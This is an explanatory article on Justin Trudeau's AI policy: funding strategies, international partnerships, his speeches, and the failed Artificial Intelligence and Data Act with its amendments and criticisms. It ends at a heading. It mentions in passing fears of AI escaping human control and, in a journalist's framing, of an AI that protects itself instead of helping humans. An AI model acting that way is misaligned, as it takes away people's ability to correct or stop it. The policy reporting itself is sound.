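# Justin Trudeau on Canadian AI regulation and the Canadian AI Safety Institute

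## Who is Justin Trudeau, and how did his government approach AI before 2022?

Justin Trudeau was Prime Minister of Canada from November 2015 to March 2025. He is the eldest son of Pierre Trudeau, who held the same office for more than fifteen years. He taught school in Vancouver before winning a Montreal seat in the House of Commons in 2008. He became leader of the Liberal Party in 2013 and took it from third place to a majority in the October 2015 election. He won again in 2019 and 2021, both times without a majority. On 6 January 2025, with the Liberals far behind in the polls and many of their own MPs calling for him to step down, he announced he would resign once the party had chosen a new leader. Mark Carney succeeded him that March.

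Before 2022, Trudeau's government treated AI mainly as an industry to build. It paid for researchers, institutes and company projects, and promoted AI principles abroad. The few binding rules it made for AI covered the federal government's own use. It first proposed a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), in June 2022, but the law never passed.

A government bill in Canada must pass three readings and a committee study in the elected House of Commons, then the same stages in the Senate, before the Governor General gives it royal assent. Prorogation, which the prime minister requests, ends a session of Parliament. Government bills that have not passed by then have "died on the order paper", a phrase recorded in *Understanding Statutes*. Dissolving Parliament for an election has the same effect. The House can agree to resume a bill where it stopped after a prorogation,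 but not after an election, when the government has to start over.

### The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy

Canada's head start in AI came from a few researchers who kept working on unfashionable ideas. Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto from 1987, and Yoshua Bengio, at the Université de Montréal from 1993, worked on neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many simple connections) when most of the field expected little from them. From 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a publicly and privately funded research organisation, supported a programme led by Hinton. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a deep neural network, and this soon became the field's dominant method. Richard Sutton, at the University of Alberta from 2003, helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by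 trial and error from rewards.

By 2017 American companies were hiring these people and their students. According to the University of Toronto's *Trudeau gets his geek on at U of T, talking AI*, an account of a business conference that year, Hinton worked at Google, the Toronto professor Raquel Urtasun headed Uber's self-driving car lab in the city, and Hinton's former student Russ Salakhutdinov was in charge of AI research at Apple.

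The federal government responded in its March 2017 budget with $125 million (all sums here are in Canadian dollars) for a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, run by CIFAR. The Prime Minister's Office later called it the world's first national AI strategy. According to the Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the strategy would get the main research centres to work together and attract AI investment from companies to Canada.

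Most of the money went towards recruiting and training researchers. CIFAR used it to create the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which give university researchers several years of flexible funding, and to support three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the new Vector Institute in Toronto. The Government of Canada (2022) reported that by June 2022 the programme had recruited more than 100 chairs, half of them from abroad, and the institutes had trained over 1,500 graduate students and postdoctoral fellows. The strategy contained no rules for AI. The closest it came was a CIFAR programme on AI and society, which held workshops for researchers and "policy labs" for public servants.

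Sources disagree about when the second phase began. The *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the official outline from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department in charge, dates it 2021 to 2031, while the Prime Minister's Office gave 2022. Both dates have a basis, since the 2021 budget committed $443.8 million over ten years and the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched the phase on 22 June 2022, six days after the government introduced AIDA. CIFAR received $208 million, the business-led clusters described below $125 million, the three institutes $60 million, and computing capacity for researchers $40 million. The Standards Council of Canada received $8.6 million for work on AI standards, the only part of the package close to regulation. The government added $174 million in late 2024.

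ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) found that the strategy's clearest success was in research. There were 129 chairs in 2023–24, against a target of 135 for 2026, and 61% of the chairs who answered a survey had considered a post abroad before taking the Canadian one. This is consistent with the claim that the money kept people in the country, but does not prove it. In the same survey, 84% of chairs called the strategy extremely important, which is to be expected because it pays them.

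Other results were worse. Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers fell from 10% in 2019 to 3% in 2022, according to figures ISED took from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank. The number in Canada grew, but more slowly than in other countries. The $40 million computing project ran one to two years late on most of its milestones, while large language models were sharply increasing demand for chips. Only 4.7% of Canadian firms had adopted AI as of 2024, which ranked the country 28th in the OECD. The Dais, a policy institute in Toronto, similarly concluded in its *Submission to the Consultation on Canada's Renewed AI Strategy* that, after eight years, leadership in research had not produced broad gains in innovation or productivity. The strategy was designed to retain professors and kept many of them, but it offered much less to organizations such as trucking firms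 and hospitals.

### Scale AI and its jobs forecast

Under a second programme, for industry, the government chose five "superclusters" in February 2018. These were business-led consortia that would share the cost of research projects with the government. One of them, Montreal-based Scale AI, was to bring AI into supply chains. That December Trudeau announced a federal contribution of $230 million, to be matched by companies, and forecast that it would create more than 16,000 jobs and add over $16 billion to the economy in ten years, according to the transcript in the Prime Minister's Office's *PM Trudeau announces investment in AI to create over 16,000 jobs*. Renewed funding in 2023 brought the federal total to as much as $284 million. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database lists a further increase of $67.6 million on 12 March 2025, two days before Trudeau left office.

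The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *The Innovation Superclusters Initiative* (2020) was the first independent check on the five clusters, for which the government had projected 50,000 jobs and $50 billion in added GDP over ten years. By March 2020 the department had planned to spend $104 million but had spent only $30 million, more than half of it on administration. The budget officer estimated that the full budget would create roughly 27,000 direct jobs, based on the funded projects' job forecasts, which averaged about 14 for each $1 million of public and private spending. The GDP target looked further out of reach, since it required each dollar spent to produce $25 of output, while studies of research spending usually find between $3 and $8.

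At that point, Scale AI had 11 projects with $83 million in public and private funding and 970 expected jobs. At that rate, $460 million (the federal $230 million plus an equal match) would produce about 5,400 jobs, a third of the forecast. The comparison is rough because the budget officer counted only direct jobs and had to estimate the figures for projects that reported none.

Later reviews do not settle the question of jobs. ISED's *Audit of the Innovation Supercluster Initiative* (2023) examined management controls, not employment, and found them broadly satisfactory. It reported that by March 2022 Scale AI had received $74 million of its $230 million, the smallest share of any of the five clusters. ISED's *Summary of the Innovation Superclusters Initiative (ISI) Evaluation*, which covers the years to March 2021, concluded that it was too early to judge the full effect on jobs and that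 inconsistent data made judging harder. *Global Innovation Clusters* (2024), a study the department commissioned from the consulting firm EY, estimated about 35,000 full-time-equivalent jobs across all five clusters by early 2024. That estimate relies on unaudited data. It also includes jobs at suppliers and in the shops where employees spend their wages, so it does not measure the same thing as the budget officer's figure.

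Job forecasts for Scale AI vary widely. The OECD's *Scale AI (Canada)*, a case study based on five interviews and published documents, gives 9,800 jobs expected by 2028. Scale AI's *Corporate Plan 2026-2027* (2026) projects 6,000 from its second five-year mandate alone, while Scale AI's *Our impact* page still gives the original 16,000. All of these figures are expectations, and no reliable count is available of the people who hold a job today because of the 2018 announcement.

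### From Charlevoix to the Global Partnership on AI

Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018 and used it to put AI on the agenda. On 7 June, Trudeau and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced a Canada–France Statement on Artificial Intelligence. It called for an international study group of experts from government, industry and civil society. According to the summary reproduced in Mila's *Signing of the Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, the group would become "the global reference" on AI issues. Two days later, the G7 leaders met in Charlevoix, Quebec, and adopted the Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence. In this non-binding document, they committed to "human-centric" AI, to training workers and to supporting research on safety and trust.

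The study group took a more definite form on 6 December 2018, when Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence at a G7 conference in Montreal. The conference drew about 150 participants, according to ISED's *G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence*. McIntyre (2018) reported in *Canada and France plan an international panel for ethical AI* that the panel's mandate was to guide policy and the responsible adoption of AI, "grounded in human rights". The obvious model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments.

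The resulting body was looser. The United States initially stayed out because it worried that the body would lead to heavy regulation, and joined only in 2020. By then the panel had become the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which began work in June 2020 with fifteen founding members, including the European Union. The OECD hosted its secretariat in Paris, and expert centres in Montreal and Paris supported its working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. GPAI produced reports and pilot projects but never acquired the standing of the climate panel. In July 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's own AI work, keeping the name.

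In a December 2019 mandate letter, Trudeau told Champagne, then foreign minister, to advance international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. No such ban existed when Trudeau left office.

### The first rules

In May 2019, the government launched two domestic initiatives with little legal weight. The first was the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, a group of researchers and executives who would advise it on building up Canada's strengths in AI. A week later, the government published the Digital Charter, a list of ten principles such as control over one's own data, transparency, and "strong enforcement and real accountability". Nobody could go to court over a breach of the charter without legislation to give it effect.

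The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019, imposed duties, but only on federal departments. It applies when software makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a visa or a benefit. A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it starts using such a system, publish the results, and update them when the system changes. The directive covers systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020 and exempts national security systems.

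The assessment is a questionnaire. The version described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions that measure risk (what the decision is about, how the algorithm works, what data it uses) and 41 that measure what the department has done to reduce that risk. The risk score is a percentage of the maximum, and each quarter of the scale corresponds to a level. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points gets 15% off its risk score, so a system at 55% would drop from Level III to Level II. The table gives the main requirements as the directive first set them.

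| Level | Expected effect of the decision | Expert review | Who decides | Explanation to the person | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (0–25%) | Little or none; brief and reversible | None | The system may decide alone | General account of common results | None |
| II (26–50%) | Moderate; short-term, probably reversible | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | On request, after a refusal | None |
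| III (51–75%) | High; lasting and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A human makes the final decision | With every refusal | The department's top official |
| IV (76–100%) | Very high; irreversible | At least two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | A human makes the final decision | With every refusal | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The step from Level II to Level III matters most, because a machine may not make the final decision at Level III or above. The department that wants to use a system fills in the scoring questionnaire itself, and the main check on lenient scoring is that the results are published. Still, the government had graduated rules for automated decisions in force three years before it proposed anything comparable for companies.

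The government first tried to regulate private-sector use of AI with Bill C-11, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2020, which it introduced in November 2020. It was a privacy bill with an AI clause. Companies would have had to give a general account of any automated system they used to make predictions, recommendations or decisions with significant effects on people. Anyone subject to such a decision could have asked for an explanation of it and the source of the personal information used to make it. The bill gave no right to contest the decision or have a human review it.

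While Bill C-11 was before Parliament, the Clearview AI case showed the need for stronger privacy law. In February 2021, federal privacy commissioner Daniel Therrien and three provincial counterparts found that Clearview, an American company, had broken Canadian privacy law by collecting billions of face images from the internet without consent. In June, Therrien found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had broken the Privacy Act by using Clearview's service. He could not fine the company. Bill C-11 would have allowed penalties of up to 3% of a company's global revenue, but Therrien thought the bill as a whole was "a step back" for privacy.

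The bill never reached committee, and it died when Trudeau called an early election in August 2021. In June 2022, the government reintroduced most of the bill's privacy provisions in Bill C-27 and added AIDA.

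## What has Trudeau himself said about AI?

Trudeau spoke about AI mostly at business conferences and international summits, while innovation ministers introduced and defended the government's bills. His argument changed little from 2017 onwards. He said that AI would transform the economy, that Canada should profit from it, and that governments should set a framework so that most people gained. He talked about jobs, inequality, disinformation and, late in his time in office, electricity. In the statements examined, he did not discuss human extinction or people losing control of AI systems.

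### Speeches from 2017 to 2020

Shivon Zilis, who worked with Tesla and OpenAI, interviewed Trudeau on stage for 20 minutes at the University of Toronto's 2017 business conference. Trudeau compared AI to a chess computer that makes "leaps of instinct" as well as calculations, according to the University of Toronto. He hoped to draw companies such as Google to Canada. He expected some of their employees to "sneak out the back door" and start their own companies, as he had seen video-game developers do in Vancouver in the 1990s.

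He also raised the ethical problem of a self-driving car that must either hit a pedestrian or swerve into oncoming traffic. He did not say what the car should do, but said he was glad Canadians were thinking about such questions in a country with a Charter of Rights and Freedoms and "a decent ethical and moral framework". The Charter is the part of Canada's constitution that protects individual rights. It binds governments, not private companies, so Trudeau was citing it as a source of values rather than as a rule for how carmakers must program their cars.

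In 2018 Trudeau began to speak in general terms about rules. At a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said leaders had "a responsibility to shape the rules and principles" for AI, according to MIT News's summary of an Associated Press report. In Paris on 12 November, he asked how to make technologies "more beneficial to humanity than detrimental", as Kaye reported in *We need to set up a framework within AI for good*.

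In his Montreal speech that December, in which he announced the Scale AI money and its 16,000 jobs, Trudeau called AI "nothing short of revolutionary" and said "we're entering uncharted territory", according to the official transcript from the Prime Minister's Office. He said that if Canada wanted to lead the world in AI, it also had to address "some of the ethical concerns". He did not name any of them and moved on to the expert group that Canada and France were setting up.

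That group had become GPAI by December 2020, when Trudeau opened its first summit by video. The full text of his speech is in Trudeau (2020), *Remarks by Prime Minister of Canada Justin Trudeau*. His main example was BlueDot, a Toronto company that had used AI to spot and track the spread of COVID-19 early. He called for "collaborative governance" and said innovation could "create new challenges when left unchecked". The Canadian Press' *Trudeau stresses digital tech's potential — and dangers — at global AI summit* (2020) presented this as a warning about "unbridled digital technology", which is stronger than anything in the English text. Trudeau also pointed to the privacy bill his government had introduced the month before as an example of action at home.

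### From Hard Fork to the Paris summit

In June 2024, Trudeau gave an interview to *Hard Fork*, a New York Times technology podcast. Vegh (2024) reproduced long passages from it in *A Hard Fork for Justin Trudeau*. Vegh is a Liberal donor who picked the passages to praise them, so the selection probably flatters Trudeau.

Trudeau said one of his "biggest preoccupations" was how to make technology improve everyone's life when the gains tend to go to people who are already rich. He wanted AI to help everyone, "not just those who own the algorithms or the computing power". He said AI would be on the right track if it lifted people out of poverty instead of widening the gaps between "haves, have-nots and have-yachts".

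He then said that fifty years ago governments could control what crossed their borders, including books. Some had abused that power horribly, he said, "but we at least had the tools". Now a citizen might be connected to a server in Romania or reading misinformation from Iran, and governments could no longer protect people in a large part of their lives. He wanted to put more responsibility on the "mega platforms". He was talking about online services in general, and in the passages Vegh chose, he asked for "a conversation" about the platforms' responsibilities but didn't name a law.

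On 20 September 2024, Trudeau appeared in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, who had by then called AI an existential threat. One Young World's *How can humanity make AI a force for good?* lists the event as a 25-minute session at a summit for young leaders and names Valérie Pisano, the head of Mila, as the third speaker. Trudeau's written statement in the Prime Minister's Office press release for the day was about young Canadians getting "good-paying jobs and a fair chance to succeed" and making Canada a world leader in AI "adoption and safety". The release's mention of "emerging risks associated with the most advanced AI systems" came from the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne.

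Later that month, alongside the French president, Trudeau said he had talked with Bengio in recent weeks about AI's potential "and its related dangers", but did not say what the dangers were. He then called for AI to respect "the rule of law, human rights, and democratic values", according to the Prime Minister's Office transcript, *Remarks during the visit of the President of France, Emmanuel Macron*. He added that AI could reduce inequality, but only through "smart policy" made with allies.

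At a summit of chief executives in Lima on 15 November 2024, held alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting, Trudeau said AI would touch every job within five to ten years: "It is coming. It is inevitable." He compared it to the arrival of electricity. He called energy AI's "biggest limiting factor" and said it was something he had been "really, really obsessing about lately". He said Canada had an advantage because its grid was already 80% clean and the country was expanding nuclear power.

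In APEC's *15 Quotes from Prime Minister of Canada Justin Trudeau* (2024), Trudeau also said Canada was working to keep AI, as far as possible, from being used for "evil purposes". "But more importantly", he said, AI had to "empower everyone", under a framework that at least the democratic countries should share.

Trudeau made his last major statement on AI in office at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He had already announced his resignation, and AIDA had died five weeks earlier when he had Parliament prorogued. At a roundtable the day before his speech, he argued that AI would need large nuclear reactors, since the alternative was "coal-powered AI from other parts of the world". He said, "As an environmentalist, for me, the debate is over," as quoted in paNOW's *AI shouldn't only benefit ultra-wealthy 'oligarchs,' Trudeau tells global AI summit* (2025).

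In his speech on 10 February, Trudeau called for guardrails, transparency and accountability. He said AI should serve people in rich and poor countries, not just "ultrarich oligarchs whose only concern is the value of their stock portfolio". Western Standard's *Trudeau warns AI polluting social media with 'empty slop and cunning disinformation'* has more of the text. He repeated the joke about "have-yachts" and said he wanted the middle class "at the centre of AI". He told the other leaders that their grandchildren would "judge us harshly" if they failed to act.

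He also wanted to avoid "the kind of heavy-handed regulation that stifles innovation" (quoted in Hemmadi, 2025, *U.S. claims AI for its own*). His position fell between those of two speakers the next day. JD Vance, the American vice-president, attacked European regulation and said too many rules could kill the industry, while Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, defended the EU's AI Act. Trudeau wanted rules but did not say which ones, or at what point useful regulation became heavy-handed.

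Part of Canada's technology industry preferred Vance's message. BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* quotes the president of Shopify, the country's best-known technology company, who shared Vance's speech with the words "Optimism over fear." Trudeau made much the same case in private as in public. In recordings BetaKit obtained of him speaking behind closed doors at an economic summit in Toronto three days before the Paris speech, he asked how to make sure people used AI "responsibly as a way of empowering citizens" to make better-informed choices.

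### Since leaving office

Trudeau gave his first public address after leaving office at the World Knowledge Forum in Seoul on 9 September 2025. AI was part of the forum's theme, but he spoke mainly about resilience, openness and democracy. Manila Bulletin's *Resilience, good people needed as world shifts to new civilization* (2025) quotes him as saying that his optimism "comes down to good people". The warning in the same article that AI "carries the potential for catastrophe" came from Chang Dae-Whan, the forum's founder, not Trudeau.

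Trudeau made his most recent and bluntest statement on 22 September 2026, when he spoke to more than 1,300 people at Brown University in Rhode Island. He said that governments "should not have to" regulate AI but need to. AI had moved "so fast that the letter of the law was unable to keep up", he said, and was now heading in a direction that was "quite frankly, unknown". According to Brown University's *At Brown, Justin Trudeau discusses U.S.-Canada relations, global conflict* (2026), he also warned that AI could create catastrophe, although that word comes from the university's summary, not a direct quotation. He again compared AI's possible benefits to those of electricity.

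Five days earlier, The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) had described a week of heated argument about the risks AI poses to humans. The heads of some of the largest AI companies were calling for action, and Donald Trump was strongly opposed. The timing probably matters, because anyone discussing AI regulation on an American stage that month would have had this dispute in mind.

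Trudeau's explanation for the lack of an AI law, the speed of the technology, is incomplete. AI did change quickly between 2022 and 2025, but his government had a bill before Parliament for two and a half of those years and did not pass it.

### What stayed the same and what changed

Trudeau's most consistent theme is talent. He promoted Canada in 2017 by citing its graduates and open immigration, in 2024 by citing a three-week programme for skilled workers, and in 2025 by naming Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Sutton. He appealed to democratic values almost as consistently, citing the Charter in 2017, human rights in 2018 and "like-minded partners" in Paris. He usually used these values to promote Canada too. In 2017 he said that in some parts of the world ethical decisions "wouldn't be as top of mind". According to MIT News's summary of a Boston Globe report, he argued at the MIT conference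 that Canada's diversity would produce AI built by teams who understood human needs better.

Trudeau has always talked about jobs when discussing AI, but his emphasis has changed. In Montreal in 2018, he described AI as a source of new jobs. By the Paris summit, he was also citing possible job losses, a concern he had touched on in 2017 when talking about automation in transport.

Among the statements on AI examined, Trudeau first mentioned energy in Lima in November 2024, and he described it as a recent obsession. By then his government was trying to attract investors in data centres, which need a great deal of electricity. Clean power let him present AI investment as compatible with his climate policy.

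Trudeau was already concerned about inequality in 2018, but he later became much more willing to blame someone for it. That year he said the new economy should benefit "the greatest number", an uncontroversial goal. In June 2024 he said the owners of algorithms and computing power might take the gains instead. He called them "oligarchs" in February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office with an administration friendly to the technology industry.

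### Did he ever address extinction or loss of control?

Some AI researchers, including Bengio, fear that an advanced system could pursue its own goals without people being able to correct or stop it, and that this could end in human extinction. Trudeau did not address that possibility in the statements examined. The dangers he described were usually things people might do with AI: spread disinformation, use it for "evil purposes" or keep the profits. His remark at Brown about an "unknown" direction comes closest to that fear because it concerns the course of the technology itself, but he did not say that AI might escape human control.

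AI safety often came up around Trudeau's appearances. Kaye's article on the 2018 Paris event mentions fears of an AI that protects itself instead of helping humans, but the journalist added that point. The other guest on Trudeau's *Hard Fork* episode was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had come to warn of a reckless culture at the company, according to The New York Times' *A Conversation With Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada*. In May 2024 Trudeau also took part by video in the AI Seoul Summit and endorsed the leaders' joint declaration, the Prime Minister's Office reported. The summit continued a series on AI safety that Britain had started in 2023.

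In an autumn 2023 television interview, Vassy Kapelos of CTV directly asked Champagne, Trudeau's innovation minister, whether AI posed a risk to humanity. "I'll let the experts debate what it could do," Champagne replied, adding that the job was to "move from fear to opportunity". Kapelos asked again whether AI was an existential threat, and Champagne again did not say. He did accept, according to CTV News' *Does AI pose a risk to humanity?*, that "we need to prevent the really bad stuff" experts had warned about.

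This was evasive, but the government still acted. *Champagne explores Canadian AI safety institute, touts country's role on 'transformative technology'* (Hemmadi, 2023) reported that within weeks Champagne was at Britain's AI Safety Summit, considering a Canadian safety institute and watching whether allies would require licences for the most advanced AI. The government launched the institute a year later. Trudeau's silence is weak evidence of what he believed, because a politician can take a risk seriously enough to fund research on it and still avoid a headline about the end of humanity. But in the major speeches examined, he never explained to Canadians why some scientists wanted such an institute.

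### Regulated growth or promotion?

A sympathetic reader can find a consistent case for regulated growth in Trudeau's statements. He asked for some kind of framework in 2018, 2020, 2024 and 2025, and still wanted regulation in 2026, when he no longer had an industrial policy to promote. The Toronto recordings suggest that he still discussed the subject when the press was absent. In Paris, he called for guardrails as the American government was turning against them and some Canadian technology executives were supporting that shift.

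A more sceptical reader would note that Trudeau spoke about AI at a start-up conference, a funding announcement and a summit of chief executives. In its own description of the *Hard Fork* episode, the Times says he shows off his efforts to make Canada a leader in AI, and Pixel Envy's *Justin Trudeau on 'Hard Fork'* treats the appearance as partly promotional. On the day he denounced oligarchs in Paris, he also met the heads of Anthropic, the chipmaker AMD and other companies. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he presented Canada to them as "an ideal partner for AI innovation".

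Such meetings are part of a prime minister's work and do not show that his concerns were insincere. His lack of detail about rules is harder to dismiss. Trudeau could tell an audience how many jobs a project would create, how fast an engineer could get a visa and how clean the electricity grid was, but in the remarks quoted here he never mentions AIDA or says what a company would have to do before releasing a risky system. Prime ministers usually leave the clauses of a bill to a minister, but they tend to publicly promote the laws they care about.

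Trudeau repeatedly raised the question of who would profit from AI, before different audiences and in increasingly sharp language, even when he was courting the people who stood to profit most. His remarks on inequality are convincing evidence that he wanted regulated growth. He said little about the safety of AI systems beyond assurances that Canada would be responsible, so his position on safety is better described as promotion.

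## What would Canada's AI bill have required, and why did it fail?

The government introduced AIDA on 16 June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, after two parts on privacy. The act would have required companies to identify and reduce the risks of high-impact AI systems, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue for the worst conduct. The first draft left most of the important details to later regulations, and the minister had to rewrite much of it 17 months after tabling it. The bill was still in a House of Commons committee when Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, so it lapsed.

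### Whom the bill covered

AIDA would have applied to companies that designed, developed, supplied or ran AI systems in international or interprovincial trade. It would not have applied to federal institutions, or to any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies. Cabinet could have exempted other federal or provincial agencies by regulation. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) gives the original wording and the later changes.

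The bill defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage, or economic loss suffered by an individual. "Biased output" meant a result that treated someone worse, without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race, sex or age. Output meant to reduce a group's disadvantages did not count as biased.

Most of the duties applied only to high-impact systems, which the bill defined as those that met criteria "established in regulations". No such regulations existed. Elizabeth May, the Green Party leader, called this a tautology in a debate recorded on openparliament.ca and asked, "When will we know what the bill means?"

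### A hiring-software company under the 2022 text

Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to employers across Canada and has $2 billion in global revenue.

It would first have had to assess whether its product was high-impact. The bill gave no answer, but the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, which ISED published in March 2023, named employment screening as one of the areas of interest. The company could therefore have expected the other duties to apply:

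- **Mitigate.** It would have needed measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output. It might, for example, have tested whether the software ranked women below equally qualified men.
- **Monitor.** It would have had to check that it was following those measures and that they worked.
- **Publish.** It would have had to post a plain-language description of the software's intended use, its output and the measures against risk. An employer running the software would have had to publish a similar description of how it used it.
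- **Report.** It would have had to notify the minister as soon as feasible if use of the software caused, or was likely to cause, "material harm", another term left to regulations.

The company would also have had to keep records of all this and, if it used anonymised data, set rules for anonymising and managing that data. AIDA would have given rejected applicants no right to complain to a regulator or claim compensation.

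The minister could have demanded the company's records. If he had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, he could have ordered an audit at the company's expense and then ordered the company to fix what the audit found. If the software posed a serious risk of imminent harm, he could have made the company withdraw it. He could also have appointed a senior official in his own department as AI and Data Commissioner, with whatever powers he chose to delegate, but the bill did not require him to.

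The bill set two tiers of fines, each with a lower maximum for summary conviction, the simpler kind of criminal proceeding. Every maximum was the greater of a fixed sum and a percentage of the previous year's global revenue.

| Offence | Procedure | Maximum fine | For this company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaching the duties, or obstructing or misleading officials | Indictment | $10 million or 3% | $60 million |
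| Same | Summary | $5 million or 2% | $40 million |
| Using unlawfully obtained personal data, or releasing certain harmful systems | Indictment | $25 million or 5% | $100 million |
| Same | Summary | $20 million or 4% | $80 million |

The offence would have been failing to carry out the duties, not producing a biased ranking, and a company could have defended itself by proving due diligence. The 5% tier required a guilty state of mind. For example, the company would have had to train its software on data it knew or believed came from a crime, or recklessly release a system that was likely to cause, and did cause, serious physical or psychological harm. For economic loss, such as a missed job, prosecutors would have had to prove intent to defraud. Careless discrimination would therefore usually have exposed this company to at most $60 million in fines. Individuals convicted in the 5% tier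 would have faced up to five years less a day in prison.

### The amendments of November 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the government tabled AIDA, and the bill had no specific rules for systems like it. In September 2023 Champagne told the House industry committee that he was considering changes to the bill. Two days later the committee asked for drafts of the changes, and it received the full amendments on 28 November, along with the explanations in ISED (2023).

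The amendments replaced the missing definition with a list of seven uses that would make a system high-impact:

1. decisions about employment, including recruitment and pay;
2. decisions about whether to provide services to a person, which ones, at what cost or in what order;
3. biometric identification without consent, or the use of biometric data to judge behaviour or state of mind;
4. moderating or ranking content on online platforms;
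5. health care and emergency services, except medical devices that other rules already covered;
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies;
7. helping police officers enforce the law.

Cabinet could have changed the list by regulation. The hiring software clearly belonged to the first class, and the amendments divided the duties between its maker and its operator. Before the first sale, the maker would have had to assess the software's likely effects, test its safeguards, build in features for human oversight, make sure it was reliable, and write a manual. The operator would have had to supervise it and collect feedback from users. If the software caused serious harm, or its safeguards against serious harm turned out not to work, the operator would have had to report to the commissioner and shut it down until it had better safeguards. ISED meant this to include near misses.

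The amendments would have given developers of general-purpose systems similar duties. These developers would also have needed a qualified third party to check their compliance before release, which the amendments did not require for high-impact systems. They would have had to make "best efforts" to let the public identify AI-generated text, images, audio and video, for example through watermarks. Any AI system that a person could mistake for a human would have had to disclose that it was AI.

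One change narrowed the bill so that companies would have had to show compliance only once a system was on the market or in use, not during research and development. A developer could therefore have trained and tested a very capable model internally without meeting AIDA's requirements. That would have been a serious gap for anyone worried about losing control of AI, because some of the dangers could arise before release.

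The commissioner gained powers of their own to enter business premises, copy data, test systems and conduct audits. The minister could request an audit, but the commissioner had to refuse if there were no reasonable grounds for one. The minister kept the power to order a system fixed or shut down.

### The main criticisms

Many critics objected first to how the government had drafted the bill. Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* reports that AIDA surprised many people when it appeared in a bill mainly about privacy, with no significant consultation beforehand. Champagne replied that officials had received extensive feedback since tabling the bill and had used it in the amendments. This was true, but it did not answer the complaint about consultation before the bill was tabled.

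Only nine of more than 300 meetings on the bill were with civil society, according to a widely repeated figure. Longterm Wiki's *Canada AIDA*, a machine-written summary, repeats it without establishing its source. It probably comes from Andrew Clement, a University of Toronto professor emeritus, who in late 2023 tallied a list of meetings that ISED had given the committee. Those meetings took place after the bill was tabled in June 2022, so the figure is evidence that business dominated the talks on revising AIDA, but it doesn't measure earlier consultation.

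Critics also saw a conflict of interest in having ISED both promote the AI industry and regulate it. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, note that the government explicitly tied much of the bill to economic development. ISED answered that the commissioner's office would be structurally separate from its other work, and the amendments would have written some of that separation into law. This reply was only partly convincing, because the commissioner would still have been an ISED official, and the minister would have exercised the commissioner's powers if nobody held the post.

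On the exemption for government, ISED pointed out that the Charter already binds public bodies and that federal departments must follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. It added that AIDA would cover commercial products sold to police, courts and hospitals. Under that approach, a company selling facial recognition to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police would have had duties under the bill, but neither the force nor a federal agency that built its own tool would have. The exemption for defence and intelligence was broader because it also exempted products under those agencies' control.

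In *Regulating AI in Canada* (2023), the Ottawa law professor Teresa Scassa criticised the bill's definition of harm for focusing on individuals. A recommendation algorithm might damage an election or a minority community without causing any one person a provable loss. The amendments would have required cabinet to consider effects on society and human rights when it changed the list of high-impact uses, but they did not change the definition of harm. Companies would still have had to mitigate only individual harm and biased output. Blair Attard-Frost, who studies AI governance, argued in a 2023 brief that the bill also left gaps in the protection of artists and other creators from generative AI.

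Industry complained mostly about vagueness and cost. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the amendments a "piecemeal approach" with countless unintended consequences. In a March 2024 letter to the *Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2024), industry members objected that the word "services" in the second class was too broad. When it published the amendments, ISED had already said that duties would scale with risk and that low-risk uses would need little mitigation. The amended bill also required companies to consider their size when setting up internal controls. Those provisions might have kept small firms' costs down, but companies could not have budgeted for compliance until the regulations appeared.

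Some of this openness was deliberate. An analysis apparently written by Maggie Arai of the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, and read out in the Commons, described AIDA as "far less prescriptive than the EU AI Act", according to openparliament.ca. A short law with detailed regulations is easier to update as technology changes. But Parliament has to trust a government to fill in the rules later, and AIDA's critics lacked that trust.

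Yoshua Bengio supported the bill but thought its timetable was too slow. ISED did not expect the duties to take effect before 2025. After winning the Nobel Prize in October 2024, Geoffrey Hinton called on governments in general to make the big AI companies devote much more of their computing power to safety research, a requirement AIDA did not contain.

### How the bill died

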